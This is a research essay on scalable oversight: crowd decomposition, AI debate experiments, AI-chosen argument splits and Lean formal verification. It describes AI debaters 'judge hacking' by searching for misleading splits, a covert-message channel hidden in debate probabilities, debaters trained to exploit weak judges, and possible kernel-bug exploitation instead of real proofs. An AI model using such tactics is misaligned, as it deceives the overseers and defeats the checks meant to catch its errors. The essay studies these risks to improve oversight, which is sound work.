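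After a session of about three and a half hours, the researchers tested for 39 behaviours. Developers working alone had completed 5.28 on average, while crowds of seven splitting the work had completed 29.5. A crowd therefore produced 5.6 times as much as one developer, or about 20% less per person. A panel that didn't know how each program had been written found no significant difference in quality.

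These workers had only slightly more time per turn than the relay players, but they had several advantages. The researchers had already divided the service into functions and described each one. Every contribution came with a test, and other workers reviewed the contributions, rejecting 89 of 224. The workers could also ask questions and read messages from the rest of the crowd, so they were less isolated than Ought's judges. Even so, only 54% of the code they submitted was still there at the end.

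The figure of 20% leaves out planning time, as Aghayi and LaToza did not measure how long the descriptions took to prepare. They mention an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer prepared for two weeks so that a crowd of six could work for four. That is one person-week of preparation for every six of crowd work, although any team would have needed some of that design. The short sessions also favoured the crowds. Developers working alone took 164 minutes on average to finish a first task. They spent much of that time learning how the existing code worked, which would matter less in a longer project.

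Larger studies suggest that fixed plans work for goals that people already know how to reach. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes teams of skilled freelancers who did a fixed sequence of modular tasks and handed their results on. These teams could prototype designs, develop courses and animate films in half the working time of teams that managed themselves.

Some of the same researchers then turned to goals whose stages nobody could list in advance. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) argued that microtask workflows suit only goals simple and modular enough to plan completely beforehand. They instead gave online workers roles, teams and managers, and let them reorganise as the work changed. Bernstein (2017), a co-author, described three projects run this way, including a card game with its own mobile app and an app that lets ambulance crews send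 patient information to a hospital. Outside leaders completed the projects in about six weeks. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) also concluded that fixed workflows constrain complex work.

The three projects needed 639 tasks and 3,261 hours of work, or about five hours per task, which is 30 times as long as a ten-minute turn in the relay. Their success is evidence that strangers can coordinate on complex work when they have managers and hours to learn the context, but not that ten-minute pieces would be enough. The projects also had no comparison group working to a fixed plan.

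Fixed plans may be less of a problem for checking an argument than for building an app, because an app's requirements can change halfway through the work, whereas a finished argument stays the same while people check it. But the checkers may still find that the argument was split badly. A judge of the claim about the film banned in China might have wanted a subclaim about the reviewer's attitude to the politics. Ought's judges could give a probability and explain it, but they couldn't ask for a different subclaim.

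### What companies suggest about splitting problems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's failure should not have surprised anyone who had worked in a company. He called his post a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, but it makes a substantial case against relying on factored cognition. In his view, most people in large organisations mean well but coordinate badly, because it is hard to find a good way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before.

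One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the deal is for, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. The owner may leave out a fact about the business that seems legally irrelevant, and the lawyer may not know to ask about it.

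The same thing happens when the parts of a project affect one another. On a hardware project, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software that reads its signal. A worker who sees only the laser's specifications won't think of that. Engineers on such projects therefore spend much of their time explaining their work to one another, until each understands a large part of the whole.

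Large companies do things that no individual could. Wentworth replied that a company of 100 people also puts in 100 times as many hours. Factored cognition requires more, because each person must be able to contribute by doing only a small, simple piece. He accepted that some problems can be divided this way, as assembly lines show. But he objected that a plan to make advanced AI safe by repeated splitting needs nearly everything to be divisible, and that one subproblem people can't divide properly may ruin it. If a plan had 200 necessary subproblems, each with an independent 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them were divisible would be 13%.

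Wentworth also described how a large tree could go wrong even if every worker were honest. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and send up a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each worker above may pass it on. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top may be the ones people feel most compelled to repeat, whether or not they are true.

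### Would AI workers do better than employees?

Iterated amplification would use copies of an AI system rather than employees. Copies trained only to answer the question in front of them wouldn't compete for promotion or hide mistakes to protect their careers. Economists usually blame such conflicts of interest for waste in organisations. Wentworth answered that he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who all wanted the company to succeed. People can share a goal without knowing which of a thousand details a colleague needs.

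A stronger reply is that each new employee has to learn an organisation's procedures, whereas developers could design a procedure for one AI system and use it for every copy. The rules for writing questions, passing on context and flagging doubts could then be far more elaborate than any relay team could learn. Wentworth accepted this, but said that the procedures should then be a central part of the proposals, and that researchers should test them on people. Designers can already draw on experience with human crowds. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to find out which methods for organising crowds also suit chains of language-model calls, and matches designs to goals, such as collecting several independent answers when the aim is variety.

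Defenders of amplification also object that human experiments are too small to settle the question. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, whereas the relay's longest chain had 41. Before the relay began, one researcher who was hopeful about amplification predicted that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long as solo work. A poor result was expected on both the hopeful and the sceptical view, so it did little to decide between them. But untested scale is a weak reason for confidence in amplification. Wentworth pointed out that real organisations tend to get worse as they grow, and that almost any failed idea might work at a scale nobody has tried.

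The critique also applies less directly to checking an argument than to solving a problem. The relay players had to find a method, write the program and correct it, although the website could check their final answer instantly. For a superhuman argument, the AI system has already done the equivalent of the players' work, and people only need to judge the result. A subproblem that can't be split would ruin a team's solution, but a reviewer would know which subclaim was still unchecked and could spend more time on it or give it to a specialist who could judge it whole.

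Checking is easier only if someone finds the right place to look. The 41 players had almost seven hours between them to find one faulty line, and they failed. Ought's judges had a second expert pointing out weaknesses and still didn't notice that evidence was missing. In both cases, people had to search for the flaw as well as judge it. They might do better if a capable AI system searched for the flaw and could explain it in terms they understood.

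## Does it help to let the AI choose the pieces?

The relay players had to decide how to split a problem before they understood it. An AI system that has already solved the problem can look for the split of its solution that a person can check most easily.

For example, one exercise in linear algebra asks for a proof that T² + T + I is never nilpotent for any operator T on a seven-dimensional space. A person who doesn't know these terms couldn't begin the proof. But the solution divides into seven short claims, one of which is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this by multiplying out the bracket, without knowing what λ stands for. If the opposing debater disputes this claim, the judge only has to check this one equation. But only someone who has solved the exercise could find the claim.

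An AI system can also try thousands of splits where a human expert would write one. It can tailor the split to a particular judge by using the judge's past answers to predict which steps they will get right. In debate, a second AI system then points the judge to the piece it disputes.

### The same search can mislead

These advantages are just as useful for defending a false claim. Suppose only one in 100 ways of splitting a false argument would mislead a particular judge. An expert who picks a split without knowing the judge's weaknesses would mislead the judge 1% of the time. An AI system that can predict the judge's reactions and tries 300 independent splits has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. So a judge who is 99% reliable on ordinary splits could still accept almost every false claim from this system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models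 Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of exploitation *judge hacking*.

An opponent makes it harder to mislead the judge, because the opponent searches too, looking for the flaw and the clearest way to show it. Whether letting the AI choose the pieces helps then depends on which side gains more from searching. Irving and colleagues expected the honest side to gain more, because they thought lying is harder than refuting a lie.

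Another defence is to fix the rule for splitting in advance. Jeff Wu and colleagues did this in 2021 to help people supervise a model that summarised books. The model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries. A fixed rule stops an AI system from picking a split that hides a mistake, but also from picking one that exposes a mistake.

### Splits that helped people repair programs

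Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, compared several ways of splitting the same material. They took 30 competition problems for which GPT-4 had written a faulty program, and asked 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, to repair the programs. Each program came in one of four versions:

- **Undivided:** the program as GPT-4 first wrote it.
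- **Fixed rule:** every loop and every "if" statement became a separate function.
- **Plain AI split:** GPT-4 divided the program into functions, following a few examples that the researchers had written.
- **Learned AI split:** GPT-4 also used examples of which splits had helped earlier programmers and why.

The researchers scored each split by the share of tests the program passed, added up over the repair time, so a split scored higher if people fixed more of the program or fixed it sooner. The learned splits did best. Experts fully repaired 90% of these programs, compared with 57% of the undivided ones. Less experienced programmers repaired 63% with the learned splits and 30% without a split, so the splits put them slightly ahead of unaided experts. Almost all of the benefit came on hard problems.

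In one program, the AI system moved two special cases into separate functions, one for when all the piles were empty and one for when they were all the same size. With the two side by side, programmers quickly noticed that a third special case was missing. Ought's judges had often overlooked missing evidence of this kind.

The programmers had the whole program in front of them, so they lacked skill or time rather than information. This makes the experiment more relevant to superhuman arguments than most research on debate. But they were repairing code they knew was faulty, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong. The AI system also had no reason to hide the bugs, and Wen and colleagues did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

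When people were shown two splits and asked to choose the one that would help them more, without trying either, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, using the examples from earlier repairs, was right 78.1% of the time. This favours letting the AI choose, but it also suggests that people might not notice a split designed to hinder them.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

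In most experiments on debate, the debaters choose which evidence to show, and the judge reads the whole exchange instead of one small piece. This is simpler than splitting the argument.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, argued over hard questions about science-fiction stories. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

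The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from them. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a more skilful debater might have found.

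Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 did the debating. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results by having AI debaters write up to 16 versions of each argument and keep the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges then reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. In earlier tests, people who could read the stories scored 89% on the hard questions.

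Khan and colleagues also varied how hard the AI systems searched for persuasive arguments, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. More persuasive debaters, who each faced an opponent that was searching too, made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who had no opponent, made it less accurate. One weakness is that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024. The speaker's group then repeated the test with a better-calibrated judge, and again accuracy clearly rose with the AI's skill only in debate.

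All these judges lacked information rather than ability. If the question is whether a captain knew about a plot, the honest debater can quote the sentence in which someone tells him, and any judge can understand it. But a quotation can't settle whether a step in a proof is valid if the judge doesn't understand the step. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text. They also warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

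Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped consistently only on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge. Results were mixed in mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks where the judge could see everything.

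Beating consultancy is also a low bar. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that it may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Judge accuracy can mislead too, because a judge who believes everything an AI system says will be very accurate as long as the system is usually honest, but provides no oversight. Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. For example, if a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to an honest adviser's answer and 0.6 to a dishonest adviser's, the advantage of honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

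### When the judges lack knowledge

More recent experiments with human judges hid no text and used questions outside most people's expertise. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The participants answered each question alone, then discussed it with an AI system that they knew was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The system's answers were 75% accurate, so the participants would have done better by always accepting them.

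Half of the participants also read the AI system's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, those who read the arguments relied less on the system and did better on the questions it got wrong. An overseer might value that more than a higher average, because oversight is meant to catch the system's errors.

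*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people with mainstream views and people who doubted the scientific consensus judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments about technologies that few of them knew much about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the debate group, each person read one debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in this group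 and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, in the consultancy group.

The debate group started below 50% accuracy, so some of its gain may have been a return towards chance. With about 100 people in each group, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the size of the gain suggests.

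| Study | What the judges lacked | Before help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The text | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The text | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Knowledge | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy better when the debaters could quote a text. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and 94% of those judgements were correct. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the most confident 28% of judgements were correct only 75% of the time.

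Combining judges' votes helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues put people into groups and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy further.

Results from AI judges in these debates are poor evidence of how a person would do, because the effect differed between models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

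Even the last two studies in the table did not test superhuman arguments. Their judges lacked knowledge of the subject but could understand every sentence of a short debate. None of them had to judge a step in an argument that was too difficult for them to follow.

### Pointing to a specific error

Debate may help because the judge hears criticism, or simply because the judge hears from two advisers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tried to separate these explanations using programming problems and AI judges. In one condition, two advisers each defended their own answer without seeing the other's work. The larger judge did no better with these two advisers than with one, and the smaller judge did worse. Both judges did worse than with debate. These preliminary results suggest that debate's advantage depends on the criticism.

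People benefit from criticism too. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, combined criticism with AI-chosen splits. Their system checks a mathematical solution as follows:

1. A model divides the solution in two at a suitable point, then divides each half again, until the pieces are too small to be worth splitting.
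2. A model searches for errors in the whole solution and in every piece, and describes each one it suspects.
3. A separate check determines whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The system rejects the solution if it finds at least one serious error. Otherwise, it passes the solution to a human expert.

The same AI model was much better at judging a specific error than a whole solution, scoring 0.90 and 0.68 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Nie and colleagues limited how many valid solutions the system could discard, it sent experts 46% fewer invalid solutions than methods that took a vote on the whole solution. Training the model that checks the errors increased the reduction to 57%. The system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined.

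Nie and colleagues chose weaker models, so these checkers lacked ability rather than information. But the model that judged each error also received the entire solution. The experiment therefore shows that knowing where to look helps, but not that a checker could judge a piece without seeing the rest.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues used a similar division in training, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism. Without the second critic, a model rewarded for finding errors might invent them.

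Developers can also train the system that writes the argument, which changes the argument itself and not just how someone divides it. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Zhang and colleagues report that people working under time pressure also found these solutions easier to check. But training may reward a model for sounding convincing. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

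### True statements with a slant

An AI system can also influence a judge without making a false claim or obtaining a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, proves that it is. She also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she picks evidence that suggests it did. The verdict is right and every statement passes inspection, but the judge may also come to believe that neglect was the cause, which nobody checked.

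Alice can influence the judge just by choosing which correct answer to give. Suppose the judge repeatedly asks her to name one defective bolt on a bridge that has them on both sides. If she always names one from the side that a particular contractor maintained, each answer is correct, but together they suggest that the contractor is to blame.

Holland and colleagues proved a version of this for the debate protocol in which Alice estimates how people would answer and Bob can dispute her estimates. The protocol then draws the answer to each step at random, using Alice's estimate as the probability. The judge has to allow small errors, because even an honest Alice can't know the exact probabilities. A dishonest Alice can use this allowance to send a hidden message, by moving every probability slightly up for "yes" or slightly down for "no".

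For a computation with K = 1, the least sensitive case the theorem covers, she can move each probability by almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. This changes her chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. A step that should come out as 1 half the time now does so 50.04% of the time. Six million such steps would produce about 2,500 extra 1s, roughly twice the typical chance variation of 1,200, so someone who reads the whole record could make a good guess at the message. In general, the amount of information grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, until the message is fully revealed.

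Bob can catch this by also checking whether Alice's errors lean in one direction over many steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, the protocol can detect a constant shift of about 0.007 percentage points, but the judge has to do more work to examine the whole window. The defence applies only to this way of sending a message, and wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which defective bolt to name.

The theorem is about how much information the record contains, not what a person would believe after reading it, and Holland and colleagues ran no experiment with people. A slant in the record does no harm if the judge only needs to decide whether to close the bridge, but it matters if officials later use the same record to decide who should pay for the repairs.

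### The comparison nobody has made

No controlled experiment has compared AI-chosen and human-chosen splits of the same arguments. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they compared the AI's splits only with a fixed rule and the undivided program. Ought tested splits made by human experts, on film reviews that the judges couldn't read, and got an accuracy of 69% at best. Khan and colleagues got 88%, but their tasks, judges and rules for rebuttal were all different, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI systems choose better pieces.

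A fair test would use arguments that the judges can read in full but can't assess as a whole, such as long proofs or large software changes. The researchers would need to know which conclusions are true, for example from a formal proof or extensive testing, and half should be false. They would then prepare several versions of each argument:

- the whole argument, undivided
- a split by a fixed rule
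- a split by human experts who have studied the argument
- a split by an AI system that tries to help the judge reach the right verdict
- a split by an AI system that tries to get the argument accepted, whether or not it is true

Each judge would see only one version of an argument, and every version would get the same total checking time and the same aggregator. The experts' preparation time should count toward the time each version takes. The researchers would run each version with and without an AI critic that can point to a piece, to tell whether a good result came from the split or from the critic.

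Researchers should report accepted false claims separately from rejected true ones. The comparison between the two AI systems matters most, because a developer can't know in advance which kind they have. If the helpful system's splits work better than the experts' but the persuasive system's splits mislead the judges, it would be safer to let human experts choose the pieces or to use a fixed rule, unless the critic removes the difference between the two systems.

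Such an experiment would need about 290 independent verdicts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy. Ought's experiment, by comparison, had 49 trees.

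## What does practice with proof assistants show?

For decades, mathematicians and software engineers have split long arguments into tiny steps, written in a formal language so that a proof assistant can check them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that a checker has verified exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof is therefore already split into trivial pieces, and the difficulty is how many there are.

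### Checking a lemma step by step

A formal proof begins with a statement, and the statement depends on definitions. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines a number n as even if there is some r for which n = r + r. The proof that m + n is even whenever m and n are even then goes like this:

1. m is even, so m = a + a for some a.
2. n is even, so n = b + b for some b.
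3. Therefore m + n = (a + a) + (b + b).
4. Moving the brackets twice turns the right-hand side into a + ((a + b) + b).
5. Since a + b = b + a, this equals a + ((b + a) + b).
6. Moving the brackets twice more gives (a + b) + (a + b).
7. So m + n has the form r + r, with r = a + b, and is even.

A textbook would write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) in one step. A formal proof is longer because each step may apply only a rule that the proof assistant already has, such as the rule that brackets can move in a sum. The proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step is correct.

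The *kernel* is the small program that checks each step. Some steps need only a calculation. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel checks the theorem 1 + 1 = 2 by computing both sides and confirming that they are the same.

People rarely write out steps like these. They type a command, and a larger program searches for the steps. That program doesn't have to be free of bugs, and an AI system can do the search instead, because the kernel checks the steps either one finds. The kernel, the logical rules it applies and the computer it runs on make up the *trusted base*, the parts that could let a false theorem through if they failed.

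Once someone has proved a lemma, later proofs can cite it. Hales reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code.

### How much longer a formal proof is

In 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared formal and ordinary versions of several mathematical texts. The formal files, once compressed, were about four times as long.

The ratio is far higher when a paper relies on results that nobody has formalised. The paper that found the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions is 17 pages long. In March 2026, an AI system built by the company Math Inc. formalised it in about 500,000 lines. Pruning later reduced this to about 200,000 lines, or nearly 12,000 per page.

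Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the proof follows a 1995 account of the original proof, uses two other deep theorems, and develops much further theory. A formal proof has to include any result it needs that the proof assistant's library lacks, even if a written proof could cite that result in a sentence.

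Proofs about software are also long compared with the code they verify. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processes. When researchers first verified it in 2009, it had about 8,700 lines of C code and their proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code.

### How teams divide a formal proof

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer code. A panel of 12 referees studied it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to formalise the whole proof.

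Later teams have often organised this kind of work with a *blueprint*, a document that states every definition and lemma in ordinary mathematical language, with a graph showing which ones depend on which. Colours mark the lemmas that have a formal statement, those that are ready to prove, and those that are finished. A volunteer picks a lemma and proves it from the ones it depends on, even if nobody has proved those yet. Lean accepts a placeholder for each missing proof and reports any that remain at the end.

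In 2023, Terence Tao used a blueprint to formalise a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that grow little when you add their members together. He and three colleagues had just proved the conjecture in a 33-page paper. Tao led a team that formalised the main result in three weeks, before the paper had gone to a journal, according to a comment by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Many volunteers on the team proved single lemmas without following the whole argument.

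The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. Scholze wasn't completely sure of the proof. The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, reported that volunteers verified the hard part in about six months. Scholze wrote at the time that he hadn't been able to keep all the objects in the proof in his head. Johan Commelin, who led the formalisation, told Scholze that while working he could see only one or two steps ahead. The proof assistant, Lean, always showed Commelin what remained to be proved, which was enough.

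| Project | What the team proved | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck | The Kepler conjecture, in about 500,000 lines | 22 authors and about 20 work-years, finished in 2014 |
| seL4 | That the operating system kernel follows its specification | About 20 person-years, published in 2009 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | A theorem by Clausen and Scholze | A group of volunteers, with the hard part done in six months and the rest in another year |
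| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | The main result of a 33-page paper | More than 20 volunteers, three weeks |

These teams succeeded where the players in Ought's programming relay failed, even though their members also saw only part of the problem. Each lemma came with an exact statement, so nobody had to read ten pages of a stranger's notes, and Lean immediately flagged any proof that failed. The projects are weaker evidence that people can find a decomposition without seeing the whole, because somebody who understood the proof had usually written the plan. The method also took 20 years of skilled work per theorem or program, which few claims were worth.

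### When AI systems write the steps

The work needed to formalize a proof fell sharply in 2026. Hales reports that Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines of formal proof on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI systems also began to supply formal versions of proofs they had found themselves, without a plan from a person.

On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. The Lean version of the proof was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

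The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released later that month, also came with a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could look for a shorter proof without first wondering whether the result was true.

Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November, both with Lean versions. This means that polynomially many additions and multiplications aren't enough to compute the *permanent*, a sum of products taken from a square table of numbers, though the closely related determinant is much easier to compute. Mathematicians had been trying to prove VP ≠ VNP since the late 1970s.

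Software verification also came to require less human labor. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic described how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, people had spent 20 person-years verifying a single program, seL4.

These are all successes that companies chose to announce. OpenAI's large release of 6 October gives a better idea of how often AI systems fail. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and claimed full or partial solutions to 372, or 9%. They counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. By November, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of them had come with Lean code.

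### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

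At five seconds a line, one person would need about 23,600 hours, or almost 12 working years, to read it. Random spot checks could easily miss a single false step.

The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the result the following day. They used four criteria that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

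- **The formal statement is correct.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the statement, which is part of Mathlib.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

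The comparison matters because a library of this size could contain its own definition of a familiar term. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes how one of the tools, Comparator, prevents this. The user writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem without its proof. The tool then confirms that the long "solution" file proves a theorem with the same name and meaning, using only the axioms the user permits. In this case the challenge file relied only on Mathlib, so nobody had to read Alpöge's 17 million lines to know what they proved.

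Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how long the checks took. The exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes, about 3,600 bytes per line of code. The checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. A third hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

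So many checkers were necessary because a kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding these bugs, and that people briefly found many more than usual in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some users worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner had not seen one do this unless asked.

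A bug that fools one checker is unlikely to fool several others written separately. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as set theory is consistent. Most of mathematics already depends on that assumption. Unfamiliar code can run commands on the computer when it is compiled. To avoid that security risk, the final checks used an exported file that contained only the proof.

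Anyone with a big enough computer can do this kind of verification. Buzzard's ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But software judged the leaves of these proofs, while Buzzard and Sutherland used their judgement on the statement and the choice of checks.

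A second proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, and people had to check this one by reading. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems in it.

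### What a person still has to read

No kernel can tell whether a formal statement means what somebody intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is a single line, which says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if it meets three conditions:

- The zeta function equals zero at s.
- s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number.
- s is not 1.

The zeta function equals zero at the negative even numbers, so the statement would be false without the second condition. The function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies a stand-in value there. The third condition excludes 1 from the hypothesis.

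*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement more than a year before the proof existed, so the AI system could not have shaped it. Alpöge also proved a version for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but there the statement came from the release itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that one symbol can determine whether a statement is true. The statement covers zeros whose real part is greater than 0. If it said "at least 0", it would be false, because it would include a column of genuine zeros that don't have real part 1/2.

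Other statements are far longer. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks from which all finite groups are made. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system wrote them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

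Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a definition described one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and nobody could prove it. The same reasoning applies to a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard uses as an example. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement can't be proved.

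A successful proof gives no such protection if a mistake makes the statement too weak. An unnecessary extra group on Axiom's list, for instance, wouldn't make the theorem false. Suppose a school wants a guarantee that its timetabling program never gives a teacher two lessons at once. An AI system supplies a definition, a theorem and a formal proof:

- **Definition:** Two different lessons *clash* if they have the same teacher and the same start time.
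- **Theorem:** No timetable that the program produces contains two lessons that clash.

The program then gives one teacher a lesson from 9:00 to 10:00 and another from 9:30 to 10:30. The start times differ, so the lessons don't clash under this definition. The theorem is true and every kernel accepts the proof, but at 9:45 the teacher has to be in two rooms. The definition of a clash should have been that each lesson starts before the other ends. A reviewer could find this mistake by reading one line and thinking about what the school wanted, but not by checking the proof again.

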